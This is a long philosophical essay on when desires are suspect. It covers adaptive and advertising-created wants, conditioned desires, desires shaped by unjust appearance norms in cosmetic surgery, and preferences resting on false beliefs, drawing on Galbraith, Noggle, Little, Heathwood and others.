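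Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argues that nothing is wrong with adaptive preferences as such, and that when one is troubling, it is for some reason other than being adaptive. This fits the case of the women in Andhra Pradesh, who would have been undernourished whatever they had wanted.

Even if Dorsey is right, knowing that someone has adapted can be useful, because it affects how far her preferences are evidence of what is good for her. A woman who doesn't ask for clean water because she has never expected to have any has not compared life with and without it, so her silence is only weak evidence that she doesn't need it. But the weakness of that evidence doesn't show that she is badly off. To show that, we have to examine her circumstances, such as the water she drinks, and in Barnes's cases the critics have often not examined the person's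 circumstances.

### Wants that producers create

Unlike adaptation, which mostly removes desires, advertising adds them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought this undermined a common defence of economic growth, that richer people's wants are as urgent as anyone's, so there is always good reason to produce more. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) found it contrary to common sense that wants stay just as urgent as people get more.

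Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. We should applaud anyone who finds him the goods. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and trying to satisfy his desires only stirred the demons up further, he might wonder whether he should get rid of some of them instead of seeking more goods.

Galbraith objected to justifying production by wants that it creates. In a passage that Mises Daily's *Galbraith Was Right About Advertising* quotes, he wrote that if a person's wants are urgent, "they must be original with himself". He had no such objection to wants whose origins were merely bizarre or frivolous. According to Econlib, he thought there was still "an admirable case" for satisfying them.

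Suppose the people of a town want 100 coats and its factory makes 80, which leaves 20 wants unmet. The factory then advertises until people want 50 more coats, and makes 50 more. There are still 20 unmet wants, so if the purpose of production is to reduce unmet wants, the extra coats have achieved nothing. But the number of satisfied wants has risen from 80 to 130. Whether that is progress depends on whether acquiring a desire and then having it satisfied makes people better off or only returns them to where they were.

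Friedrich Hayek, also an economist, replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He argued that we learn nearly all our wants from other people, apart from those for food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. Hayek accepted that producers try to shape what people want, but argued that each producer is only one influence among many and can't decide what a customer wants.

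Hayek seems right that a want need not be original to be important. Galbraith's worry is more convincing if it is about the methods some sellers use. Someone who reads a good novel learns what novels can be like, and her wish for another rests on that. If an advertisement makes her want a brand of gravy by showing a happy family eating it, she has learned nothing about the gravy. A producer helped create both wishes, but only the novel gave her a reason for the wish it created.

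### Conditioned desires

Psychological conditioning can produce a desire without giving the person any reason for it. In *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, Noggle (1995) describes a man whom a psychologist kidnaps and conditions. After he escapes, he still feels a strong urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees someone wearing a necktie. Jill also wants to bark at people in ties, but in her culture mourners wear ties and barking is the customary greeting. If a drug removed any distress the two felt when they kept quiet, barking would no longer seem to do the man any good, but it would still let Jill show respect, as she wants to. Noggle calls the man's desire alien and Jill's authentic.

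Agreeing to conditioning doesn't always make the resulting desire one's own, so the man's lack of agreement may not explain why his desire is alien. Hansel, who is easily distracted, chooses conditioning to make him want to work, and his new desire seems to be his own. Gretel also agrees to conditioning, but she does so because her psychologist has already conditioned her to want more of it. The desires he then implants are not her own, even though she agreed.

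Noggle's explanation begins with the ordinary case, in which someone who wants p and believes that q promotes p comes to want q, other things being equal. He argues that a "quasi-belief", which is something short of a belief, can help to produce desires in the same way. The person did not form it by weighing evidence, cannot find it by introspection and cannot argue herself out of it.

His evidence includes his own reaction a week after cutting himself with a knife. While opening a box, he pulled his hand back from the knife, although he was as sure as ever that he could use it safely. He also saw boys learning baseball flinch from the ball long after they were convinced that catching it was safer. In some experiments, rats can work out that they should avoid a food that has become tainted, but after enough repetitive training they go for it anyway.

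On Noggle's account, a desire is alien if it comes from a quasi-belief that contradicts something the person believes. Suppose the psychologist gave the kidnapped man an electric shock every time he saw a tie and failed to bark. The man now has a quasi-belief that barking at ties prevents pain, but he knows that it doesn't.

Whether Hansel's diligence is authentic depends on what made the reward effective. Suppose a colleague gives him a cookie whenever he works hard, and stops after three months. If Hansel was famished and the cookies were his only food all day, he has acquired the quasi-belief that hard work relieves hunger. If he thinks this is false, his diligence is alien, even though he asked for it. If he was well fed and the cookies made him feel that he had accomplished something, his quasi-belief is that hard work improves his self-esteem. He also believes this, so his diligence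 is authentic. A psychologist could tell the two cases apart by checking whether he works harder when he is hungry.

Noggle thinks that satisfying an alien desire can do a person good. Whether it does depends on whether the quasi-belief is false, not on whether the person disbelieves it. If barking did protect the man from pain, it would be good for him to bark, whatever he believed. Noggle still finds such desires repugnant, because they guide people's actions while bypassing their reason.

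This has the advantage of explaining a puzzling fault in a desire's origin by a more familiar one, false information. But manipulators can evade the definition. A more patient psychologist could use lies to persuade the man that people in ties attack anyone who doesn't bark. The man's beliefs would then agree with his quasi-belief, and his desire would no longer be alien. Noggle also accepts that forcible conditioning can leave someone with a desire that isn't alien, though he thinks the conditioning probably still wrongs the victim. So someone can have a serious complaint about how he acquired a desire even if there is no objection to satisfying it.

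### Three tests on one case

At sixteen Rosa wanted to be a nurse. Her family couldn't pay for the training, and over the years, without ever deciding to, she stopped wanting it. She is now thirty-five and cleans hotel rooms. The council offers her a free place on a nursing course, but she says she would rather keep her job. Elster's condition about freedom seems to imply that necessity has not shaped her preference, since she can now do either. But she lost interest in nursing when she had no such choice, and her interest may not return just because she has one now.

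One test is whether Rosa would accept the process that led to her preference if she knew about it. John Christman, a philosopher of autonomy, has defended a version of this test. Suppose a friend tells Rosa how her old ambition faded. She may be furious and sign up for the course, in which case the council was right to doubt her first answer. Or she may say she is glad it faded, because it saved her years of misery, in which case she passes the test. But a sufficiently thorough adaptation will always pass, because it also changes the standards by which the person judges it. Gretel's psychologist could likewise change her standards so that she passed.

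Consulting the sixteen-year-old Rosa instead would not help. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. On a scale from 0 for the worst life by his own preferences to 1 for the best, Paul the artist rates his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. As a banker, he would rate the banker's life 1. If we judge by his earlier preferences, we have to say that a contented banker is badly off according to values he no longer holds. If we judge by his later ones, we ignore the fact that he now cares what sort of person he becomes. Voorhoeve finds neither answer satisfactory.

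The acceptance test can also rule out preferences that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose Rosa loves walking in the hills, and then discovers that her father used to send her there so that he could see his mistress. She may be disgusted at how she came to love walking and still have good reason to go on doing it.

Another test is whether the process that formed a preference bypassed the person's reasoning. This counts against Rosa's preference, because her ambition faded without any thought on her part, and against the man's desire to bark at ties. But it also counts against a child's fondness for its mother's cooking, and against Hansel's diligence even when the cookies gave him nothing but self-esteem. And the test would miss a more reflective Rosa, who worked out at sixteen that the money would never come, that pining would make her miserable, and that she should learn to want something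 else. Her reasoning would have been good at the time, but at thirty-five her preference would be just as out of date as the real Rosa's, because it would rest on a choice she no longer faces.

The council could instead ignore Rosa's history and ask whether staying at the hotel is bad for her. If the work is wrecking her back and she can't pay her rent, her preference is suspect. But it would be equally suspect in a colleague who had turned down nursing school to clean hotels, so Rosa's history isn't what makes it suspect. If she has good friends, regular hours and a decent manager, her preference passes this test. It would also pass if the hotel's owner had secretly conditioned her to feel sick at the sight of a classroom. The job might be just as good, but the owner would have taken away her chance to compare it with anything else, and he would be profiting from that.

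None of the three tests is enough on its own, partly because there are two different things to find out. One, which concerns the council, is how far Rosa's answer is evidence of what would be good for her. Her preference formed without regard to the option she now has, and that is the important fact for this question. Khader's question about what she would want in better conditions is more useful here than any of the tests, and the council can begin to answer it by inviting her to spend a week on the course. If she still prefers the hotel afterwards, the council has little reason left to suspect her preference.

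Whether somebody manipulated Rosa is a separate question. If the owner did, she has a complaint against him even if she would have made a terrible nurse, and he cannot use her preference to defend what he did. A preference's origin doesn't seem to count against it when the preference neither ignores a live option nor comes from manipulation, as with the boy in Naples and his football club.

### What is it good to come to want?

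People can also choose, to some extent, what they will want in future, and the desire theory of welfare seems to imply that they should acquire desires that are easy to satisfy. Richard Arneson raised this problem in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), although he had earlier argued for measuring welfare by people's informed preferences. Suppose parents can encourage their daughter to love either the cello, which is difficult and expensive, or counting blades of grass, like the man in Rawls's example. On the desire theory, they apparently ought to choose the grass. Most parents would think they should first ask which is worth loving.

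*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, a machine that alters a person's brain so that she wants everything that actually happens. She never feels frustrated again, but because she never wants anything to be different, she has no motive to act and sinks into lethargy. On the desire theory, she seems to be as well off as anyone could be.

The argument that leads to the machine is hard to resist. If we judge a change of desires by the desires a person had before it, almost every change looks like a mistake, even when a child stops wanting to be an astronaut. Suppose we instead judge it by the desires she has afterwards. She could come to want to go to Mars or to take up woodworking. Either change would look good judged by the desire it produced, but the desire to take up woodworking is easier to satisfy, so she should acquire that one. By the same reasoning, it would be even better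 to acquire desires that are already satisfied.

A desire theorist could reply that changes to a person's desires should make them more coherent. Nobody should want both p and not-p, for example, or want something and want not to want it. Entering the machine is too abrupt to be a coherent development of the desires she has now. But an adult's desires are hardly a coherent development of those she had at five, and there was nothing wrong with growing up. *The Desire Machine* adds that coherence gives at most a reason not to enter, and doesn't explain why someone who had spent her whole life in the machine would be badly off.

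Another reply appeals to what people care about now. Voorhoeve argues that someone who ranked her possible preferences only by how easily she could satisfy them could not be committed to a cause or a friend, because commitment includes wanting to go on caring. This explains why most of us would refuse to enter the machine. But a person who has been through it no longer has those commitments, so the question remains whether Paul the artist or Paul the banker should judge.

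The solution that *The Desire Machine* favours is to give up the idea that one desire is as good as another. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and desire is fitting when its object is worth desiring, which may vary from one creature to another. It is fitting for a dog to want dog food, for instance, but not for its owner. A satisfied desire then benefits someone more the more fitting it is. If fᵢ is how fitting her ith satisfied desire is, her well-being is the sum

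f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

Desires for injustice or stagnation are unfitting, and satisfying them adds little to a person's well-being, so someone who leaves the machine with many of them is supposed to be worse off than before.

That doesn't follow if every satisfied desire adds something. Suppose an ordinary life contains 40 satisfied desires with an average fittingness of 0.5, for a total of 20. The machine makes a person want everything that happens, so she might have 10,000 satisfied desires. Even at an average fittingness of 0.01, they would total 100. To avoid this result, the theory would have to give most of her new desires no weight, or let the worst of them subtract from her well-being. Either way, her well-being would depend much less on how many of her desires are satisfied and much more on which things are worth wanting, as it does on Nussbaum's list.

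## Is a desire suspect when it comes from an unjust social norm?

A boy's classmates torment him because his ears stick out, so he wants a surgeon to pin them back. He means nobody any harm, no psychologist has conditioned him, and he may be right that the operation would end the teasing. The bioethicist Margaret Olivia Little discussed this kind of surgery in *Cosmetic Surgery, Suspect Norms, and the Ethics of Complicity* (1998). Her chapter is about what surgeons should do when their patients' suffering comes from a norm of appearance, a shared expectation about how people should look. Such a norm can add to what people want, as an advertisement can.

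Branford (2021), in *Enhancing Human Lives*, points out that an operation can solve the boy's problem and still give in to the standard that caused it. Classmates will judge the next boy with such ears by the same standard. Little's objection concerns the norm and its effect on other people, so it applies even when the patient is rational and well informed, and the operation goes well and leaves him better off. Amadio (2010), in *Are Cosmetic Surgeons Complicit in Promoting Suspect Norms of Beauty?*, notes that this is unusual in medical ethics, which mostly deals with what doctors owe their patients and with treatments that are inappropriate or go wrong.

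### Which norms are suspect?

Most norms of appearance don't do much harm. In many countries mourners wear black, and a guest who wears yellow to a funeral gets some odd looks. Little calls a norm "suspect" only when its content is "steeped in injustice", as Amadio quotes her. In a fuller version that Branford quotes, the content is suspect when it "reflects, flows from, and reinforces" beliefs, attitudes and practices that together form a deep injustice.

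Surgery to make black people look white is a clear case of satisfying a desire that comes from an unjust norm. The value people place on white features reflects a belief that white people are superior, grew out of a long history of oppression, and helps to keep that belief alive, whereas the taste for dark clothes at funerals is arbitrary. Little makes a similar argument about the "Barbie doll" ideal of the female body, because it belongs to a system of values that has subjugated women and treated their bodies as objects. According to IAI's *Can plastic surgery make you more authentic?*, women had 92 per cent of cosmetic procedures in the United States in 2016, while about eight in nine cosmetic surgeons are men. Women therefore do most of the conforming, but this doesn't show that the standard is unjust.

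Little's readers disagree about whether the norm against protruding ears is suspect. Branford thinks it is, because people enforce it by bullying and ostracism. Amadio thinks it is not, because the pressure on a man with such ears is not discrimination against a historically stigmatised group. Amadio's reading fits Little's test better, since the test concerns the appearance a norm requires and the injustice behind that requirement, not the harshness of its enforcement, which can be just as cruel when a child wears the wrong brand of trainers. If Amadio is right, a surgeon who pins back the boy's ears is not supporting a suspect norm, even if classmates have bullied him badly.

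Noses are harder to classify because, as Amadio says, they often differ between ethnic groups. One patient may dislike the bump on her nose because she got it falling off a bicycle, while another dislikes the same bump because it marks her as a member of a group that her neighbours despise. The operation is the same, and a patient may not be sure which reason is hers. *Surgical Passing* raises the question of whether surgery to remove ethnic features differs morally from breast augmentation or a face-lift. By Little's test, it differs only if the norm behind it is more deeply unjust, which it may not be, since she thinks norms about women's bodies can be suspect too.

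### How a well-meaning surgeon becomes complicit

Little defines people as complicit when they endorse, promote or "unduly" benefit from suspect norms and practices. They need not intend any harm. A surgeon may think racism is vile and want only to relieve her patient's misery, yet still be complicit in the racism that caused it.

A doctor may endorse the norm without meaning to. Amadio observes that the medical profession's standing adds weight to any hint of approval, and that operating in a clinic can make a wish about looks seem like a medical need. If a doctor narrows a healthy nose, people may conclude that something was wrong with it.

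Some surgeons promote norms more actively. Stahl and Vercler (2018), in *What Should Be the Surgeon's Role in Defining "Normal" Genital Appearance?*, argue that surgeons have long helped to define which bodies are normal. In the nineteenth century, physicians used Saartjie Baartman, a woman with unusually long labia, to "educate" the public. More recently, more women have sought labiaplasty, an operation that reshapes the labia, while surgeons have posted videos of it on social media. The timing doesn't prove that the videos created the demand, but a surgeon who posts them can hardly claim only to respond to wishes her patients already had. Galbraith made the same complaint about manufacturers.

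The word "unduly" matters because many people innocently earn a living from other people's misfortunes. A cancer specialist's income depends on cancer, but treating one patient doesn't cause cancer in anyone else. The cosmetic surgeon's income, by contrast, may depend on a norm that her own work helps to keep going.

Little thinks that surgeons have a duty to relieve suffering whatever its cause, and that they may "sometimes perform the surgery" on these patients so long as they "always fight the system". Her ideal surgeon never suggests or advertises the suspect operations, helps patients look for alternatives, and speaks out against the pressures on women. This surgeon operates occasionally, when there seems to be no other way to relieve real suffering.

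Speaking out against a norm may change the morality of an operation that conforms to it. Suppose two surgeons each narrow five noses a year for desperate patients. One advertises on billboards that everybody deserves a better nose, and the other gives talks in schools about where the idea of a better nose came from. Their patients benefit equally, but only the billboards give people a reason to think badly of their own noses. The talks therefore largely answer the charge that the second surgeon endorses the norm. They do less to answer the charge that she benefits from it, since she still collects her fee, and they don't affect strangers who see five more narrow noses and have never heard of her talks.

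Amadio finds Little's proposal unrealistic. He agrees that surgeons should make sure patients understand all their options, including not having surgery, but professional standards already require that. He thinks asking surgeons to campaign publicly against their own profession invites "cognitive dissonance", and suggests they could instead promote acceptance of a wider range of faces and bodies without turning patients away. This is fairly close to what Little wants. A lung surgeon can campaign against smoking without campaigning against lung surgery. If the cosmetic surgeon finds it harder to speak out because she would lose business, that suggests she does benefit from the norm.

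### Does one operation strengthen a norm?

Hofmann (2022) argues that shaping bodies to fit current ideals supports and spreads those ideals. This is plausible for a whole industry, but a single operation might seem too small to matter.

Suppose 1,000 women in a city have a feature that a local norm condemns, and each suffers 10 units because of it. An operation removes this suffering but brings 4 units of pain and expense, so the patient gains 6. Each operation also makes the feature slightly rarer and more conspicuous, which adds 0.01 units to the suffering of every woman who still has it. None of them would notice such a small increase, but the first operation imposes it on 999 women, and their total loss of 9.99 exceeds the patient's gain.

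If all 1,000 women have the operation, though, nobody is left with the feature, and the total burden falls from 10,000 to 4,000. Someone who cared only about the total would have to call this a success, unless people started condemning some other feature instead. Few of us would call it a success if the feature were dark skin. So our objection to serving a suspect norm can't be only that it makes other people suffer more. We also object that the women are changing when the people who condemn them should.

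Some ideals are worse than this, because people cannot all meet them. Moen, in *Cosmetic Surgery*, considers a comparison with a spectator who stands up at a football match. He sees better but blocks the view of the people behind him, and if everyone stood up, nobody would benefit. Not everyone can look younger than average, although everyone can have flat ears. If each of the 1,000 women took on a burden of 4 to have a face-lift and they all looked ten years younger, they would compare with one another just as before, and the total burden would rise to 14,000.

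A surgeon might reply that refusing to operate wouldn't reduce the number of operations, because her patient would go to a colleague. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that she strengthens the norm, but it doesn't answer the charge that she profits from it, just as a dealer in stolen bicycles can't excuse himself by pointing out that another dealer would have bought them.

The philosopher Heather Widdows argues that policymakers and ethicists have focused on harm to the people who have beauty procedures and neglected harm to others, including those who come to look "abnormal". She recommends treating beauty as a public health issue, like smoking, rather than a matter of individual choice. The comparison suits a harm that builds up from many tiny contributions. No single cigarette filled a bar with smoke, and governments made rules for bars instead of working out how much harm each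 smoker did.

The harm Widdows describes is different from the distress of neighbours who are upset by an interracial marriage, which ought not to count. A woman who keeps her wrinkles may not mind that her colleague has had a face-lift, but she is hurt when an employer now compares the two of them and promotes the colleague. Missing the promotion is a loss in her own life, whatever she thinks of face-lifts.

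### Who should pay for resisting?

Branford reads Little as saying that victims of bullying do not have to keep suffering for the sake of resistance. He compares them to an Uber driver whose car starts emitting black smoke. The driver is overworked and badly paid, and a new fuel injector won't change that. But if someone refused to supply the part because the terms of the work were unjust, the driver would suffer twice from the injustice. Branford adds that once the car is running, people have less reason to notice how insecure the driver's job is. A school has the same problem if its bullied pupils quietly have surgery and nobody complains about the bullies.

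Moen goes further and suggests that cosmetic surgery could make the world fairer. Nobody deserves the looks they are born with, and the people most likely to have surgery are those who were unlucky with theirs. This is a good argument for operating on the boy's ears, provided his family can afford it. The argument is weaker for a black patient who wants to look white. Her skin is a disadvantage only because other people treat her unjustly, so it is misleading to call it bad luck.

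Amadio also mentions an argument by Ravelingien and colleagues that respect for patients' autonomy requires holding them jointly responsible with their doctors. A patient who is competent to consent to an operation is also competent to answer for it. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that she and the surgeon are equally to blame. A shopkeeper who pays protection money helps keep a gang in business, but we blame him less than the accountant who does the gang's books, because the shopkeeper is trying to avoid having his windows broken.

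When the patient is a child, the parents decide. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, whose lecture Emory Report covered, said that parents who choose surgery to spare a child from teasing also send the message that "your body isn't good enough as it is". She thought that children need love and acceptance more than a body that fits in, and that there is plenty of evidence that they can flourish when they are loved and accepted. If so, even a successful operation may do the boy some harm, and his parents have a reason to hesitate for his own sake. But he has to face the teasing without them, and if he is desperate for the operation, they should be reluctant to make him wait for the teasing to stop.

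The political philosopher Clare Chambers suggests that the state may prohibit some practices, arguably including breast implants, when an oppressive norm leads people to harm themselves. Laimann, in *Should we Prohibit Breast Implants?*, defends one part of this proposal, the idea that harmful and discriminatory norms create collective obligations. A ban could help in cases like the football match, where everyone would see just as well if they all sat down. But a ban on implants would immediately burden the women who wanted them, and not the people who judge women by their breasts.

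### Are the patients dupes?

Feminists have disagreed about whether criticism of cosmetic surgery insults the women who have it. IAI reports a common view that these women are "cultural dopes". Heyes (2007), in *Normalisation and the Psychic Life of Cosmetic Surgery*, says that earlier feminist critics saw surgery as conformity to patriarchal norms of beauty, while later writers thought more than beauty was at stake. Amadio contrasts Susan Bordo, who presents the patient as a victim of cultural and commercial forces that have taught her to loathe herself, with Kathy Davis, who stresses that surgery relieves suffering whatever caused it.

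Davis objected to this view in *Remaking the She-Devil* (1991). She argued that feminist theories of beauty could not explain cosmetic surgery without undermining the women who choose it. In her view, surgery may be less about being beautiful than about being ordinary, taking control of one's life and deciding how much suffering is fair.

Little's argument doesn't require anyone to be deceived. Suppose a newsreader of fifty-five has watched her station get rid of three women her age and keep all the men. She thinks the station's standards are contemptible, but she has a face-lift because she believes, correctly, that it will save her job. She has no false beliefs and no self-loathing. Still, viewers will see one more woman of fifty-five without wrinkles, and her surgeon will profit from a norm she despises.

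Davis's account raises a problem for Little's solution. If the surgeon operates only when she sees no other way out of real suffering, the surgeon decides how much suffering is enough, and Davis describes women who want to decide that for themselves. The newsreader might not qualify, since she could look for another job. The surgeon also has to know that the operation will help, and Hofmann says good evidence about the psychological results of cosmetic surgery can be hard to provide.

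### From suspect norms to suspect desires

The phrase "suspect norms" is Little's. It is unclear who first wrote of "suspect desires", or who first sorted them by aim, source and belief. Branford, who draws on Little, asks whether the desires that a technology serves, as well as the norms, are "morally suspect". He also imagines a fruit that many people want, and gives reasons not to rush to supply it: they may want it for a nefarious purpose, their desire may come from a practice that makes outsiders suffer, or growing it may damage the environment. The first two reasons match aim and source, but environmental damage is a side effect, not a false belief.

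Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* discusses seven kinds of desire that critics call defective. They include base, artificially aroused and ill-informed desires, which roughly match aim, source and belief. But Heathwood asks whether it can be bad for a person to get what he wants, not whether anyone should help him get it. Another possible source is the economist I. M. D. Little, whose *Ethics, Economics, and Politics* (2002) defends a form of utilitarianism and begins with chapters on personal and collective utility. No firm evidence connects him with the phrase or the division.

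Even if a desire comes from an unjust norm, there may be no reason not to satisfy it. In the segregated United States, black travellers wanted guidebooks that listed the hotels that would serve them, and they wanted these only because of racism. But a publisher who supplied one was helping them get around a racist norm, whereas a surgeon who makes a black patient look white helps the patient conform to such a norm.

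A desire that has nothing to do with an unjust norm can also raise Little's problem. Suppose a woman has a broad nose of a kind her neighbours look down on. She has never cared what they think, but her glasses keep slipping off, so she has a surgeon narrow the bridge. Everyone who meets her afterwards sees one more person who got rid of that nose, and the effect on others who have it is the same as if she had been ashamed of hers. However, the surgeon doesn't earn this fee from the norm, because the woman only wanted her glasses to stay on.

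## What goes wrong when a preference rests on a false belief?

A thirsty walker wants to drink from a river, not knowing that the water is polluted and will make her ill. Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that he thinks contains gin but that contains petrol. Neither of them wishes anyone harm, and nobody has manipulated them, but helping either of them to drink would not be kind.

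Their mistakes are different, though. The man wrongly believes the drink will give him what he is after. The walker is right that the water will quench her thirst, since polluted water does that as well as clean water, but she doesn't know what else it will do.

### Means and ends

The man wants to drink the liquid in the bottle only because he wants gin and believes the liquid is gin. Philosophers call a desire like this instrumental, as opposed to a basic desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake. Heathwood gives the example of someone who wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies. If the player comes on but makes no sound, his desire to turn it on is satisfied, but he is no better off.

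Desire theorists therefore usually count only basic desires, so mistakes about means are not a problem for them. The man's desire for gin counts, and drinking the petrol would not satisfy it. Drinking the petrol would satisfy his desire to drink what is in the bottle, but that desire is not basic. Ron makes the same sort of mistake when he wants the wrong medicine for his pneumonia. Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol, even though his false belief would explain why he drank it.

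A false belief can't spoil a basic desire in this way. Someone who wants to hear the Pixies for its own sake has no further goal that the music might fail to achieve. But people can still be wrong about the thing they want. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. If she marries him, her desire to be his wife is satisfied, however badly they get on. We could say she really wanted a happy marriage and was wrong about how to get one, which would make this another mistake about means. But people's aims are not always so well defined, and she may have wanted to marry him for its own sake.

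Harsanyi explains how factual errors can affect what people want for its own sake. Someone choosing between two concerts may care about how good the music will be, which matters to her in itself, and about whether she will learn something useful. She cares about these things because of her attitudes, but whether a particular concert offers them is a question of fact, so she can be mistaken about the quality of the music just as she can about what she will learn.

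A desire can also outlive the belief that produced it. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who studies mathematics because it is useful for his work and comes to find it interesting in itself. Suppose he was wrong about its usefulness, because his firm's computers do all the calculations. His interest no longer depends on that belief, so learning the truth gives him no reason to drop the subject. The man with the bottle, by contrast, would lose interest as soon as he smelled it. So whether a false belief makes a preference suspect depends partly on whether the person would still have the preference after finding out.

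Heathwood (2019) now thinks the important question is whether a person is genuinely attracted to something or merely disposed to try to get it, so the distinction between means and ends may not be quite the right one. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* describes a father who very much wants to see A's on his son's report card. He may want this only because of what good grades lead to, yet getting his wish seems good for him. Someone who takes a drug to relax gains nothing if it has no effect, because what appealed to him was the feeling. But a heroin addict who has come to like the ritual of preparing and injecting the drug gets a small benefit from the ritual even if the drug is a dud. On this view, a man who mistakes petrol for gin would still benefit from making his petrol and tonic if he loved slicing lemons and dropping ice into a glass.

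### Good in itself and bad overall

The river is a harder case for the desire theory. If the walker wants to quench her thirst for its own sake, drinking the water would satisfy her desire but be bad for her. Many critics have concluded that her actual desires can't determine her welfare.

Heathwood replies that a theory that counts actual desires gives the right answer here, so long as it counts all of them. On the simplest version of the theory, each satisfied basic desire adds to a person's welfare in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated one subtracts in the same way. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of her satisfied desires, and f₁, f₂ and so on are those of her frustrated ones, her welfare is

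(s₁ + s₂ + …) − (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Suppose the walker's desire to quench her thirst has a strength of 5. If she drinks, she will spend the next two days wanting not to feel sick, with a strength of 10, and she will miss a trip to the coast that she wants with a strength of 6. Her total is 5 − 16, or −11. If she stays thirsty until she finds a tap, she loses 5 but gets her trip, for a total of +1. Drinking therefore leaves her 12 worse off than waiting, and we can work this out without asking what she would have wanted if she had known about the pollution.

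Heathwood argues that satisfying a desire can be good in itself but bad overall, meaning that the person's life would have gone better without it. He suggests comparing only the first few minutes after the walker's choice, before any illness begins. During that time, she is clearly better off if she drinks than if she is left with a parched throat, longing for water. He treats weakness of will in the same way. Someone who skips the dentist to avoid the drill will usually regret it, but if he were going to die right after the appointment whatever he did, he would be right to spend the time on something else.

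This seems correct about the walker. Even if the water killed her painlessly in her sleep, the explanation would still work, since she would lose all the satisfactions that the rest of her life would have brought. But it works only if the harm leaves her with more frustrations or fewer satisfactions. Suppose the river contains lead, which slowly dulls her mind. She loses interest in her friends and in the novels she used to read, and comes to strongly want a few simple things, which she always gets. Her total might then be as high as ever. If so, drinking wasn't bad overall on this account, although her old friends would call it a disaster. The desire theory has the same difficulty with deprived people who stop wanting what they lack.

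### Gadgets, drugs and terrorists

Heathwood uses the same distinction to defend desires that critics dismiss because of their origins. Someone who has stayed up late watching infomercials might badly want a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. In many such cases, he says, the buyer will no longer want the product by the time it arrives. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, called such disappointments "Dead Sea apples", which turn to dust and ashes in the mouth. Heathwood's theory counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when they get what they wanted, so receiving a product they no longer want does the buyer no good.

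Even if the buyer still likes the gadget, he may have gone over his budget to get it, which would make the purchase bad overall. If someone says that the buyer didn't "really" want it, or that the desire didn't belong to his true self, Heathwood takes this to mean that the desire conflicts with many of his others, so satisfying it would frustrate them. But if the buyer could afford the gadget and stays delighted with it, Heathwood thinks he is better off, whatever the advertiser did.

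That is plausible for haircuts but works less well for more thorough manipulation, since captors who train a man to love captivity will try to remove every desire that conflicts with it. The more they succeed, the less basis the theory gives for objecting to the result.

Heathwood set aside an even more awkward case from Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you always have a supply at hand. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and your life otherwise goes on as before. If satisfying a desire adds its strength to your welfare, and each morning's desire has a strength of 10, Parfit has added 3,650 to your welfare every year. He thinks it implausible that he has done you any favour, and most people would agree.

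No false belief is involved, since Parfit tells you exactly what he is doing, and none of your other desires has to be frustrated. Heathwood's later view avoids the conclusion by counting only genuine attraction. The addict is driven to take the drug but needn't find anything appealing about it. This amendment is sensible, but the theory explained the river case by adding up all of a person's basic desires, and it now has to leave some of them out.

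Heathwood changes his defence again for base desires. Fred Feldman imagined a terrorist who hates children, wants above all to see them suffer, and succeeds in making them suffer throughout his career. With the walker, Heathwood could point to other desires that the drink would frustrate. The terrorist may have no other desires that hurting children would frustrate, so Heathwood accepts that he is well off, though this doesn't mean that anyone ought to let him carry on. He adds that the terrorist's being well off may even explain our outrage, because we are angry partly that such a man flourishes.

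This is a reasonable claim about welfare, but it makes the desire theory less useful to anyone who wants to justify satisfying people's preferences. Heathwood suggests that if something would be good for a person, that person has a reason to bring it about, but other people may not. Other people's reasons come from how good the world would be, which may depend on whether people deserve their welfare and whether it comes from a base source.

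### Counting only informed preferences

The rival repair changes which preferences count, giving weight to those people would have if they were better informed. If the walker knew about the pollution, she would not want to drink, so her wish to drink has no weight. This approach can also give weight to preferences people don't yet have. Sobel's example is someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it.

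In an early version of this idea, Sidgwick proposed that what is good for a person is what he would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get it. The forecast must be emotional too because the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart may believe all her friends when they tell her the couple will quarrel, yet have no idea what ten years of quarrelling would feel like.

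In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi contrasts the "manifest" preferences that show in a person's behaviour with the "true" ones he would have if he were informed, careful and calm. In a later paper, he also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as those of people who wash their hands dozens of times a day because of a compulsion, or who pretend to like whatever is fashionable until they no longer know what they like. Compulsive hand-washers may have all the facts about hygiene, so Harsanyi needs a condition besides information to exclude their preferences.

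He also doesn't think every uninformed preference needs correcting. Someone who has coffee every morning and has never compared it with most of the alternatives can't be sure it is the best drink for him. But the best drink would probably be only slightly better, and his habit saves him the trouble of deciding at breakfast.

Richard Brandt, another utilitarian, tried to describe a procedure for correcting such preferences, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes his definition of it as a "process of confronting desires with relevant information", repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A smoker might picture a cancer ward each time he reached for a cigarette. Brandt ruled out rewards, punishments, the prestige of a therapist and any talk of what is good or bad, because he wanted only facts and logic to affect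 the result. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

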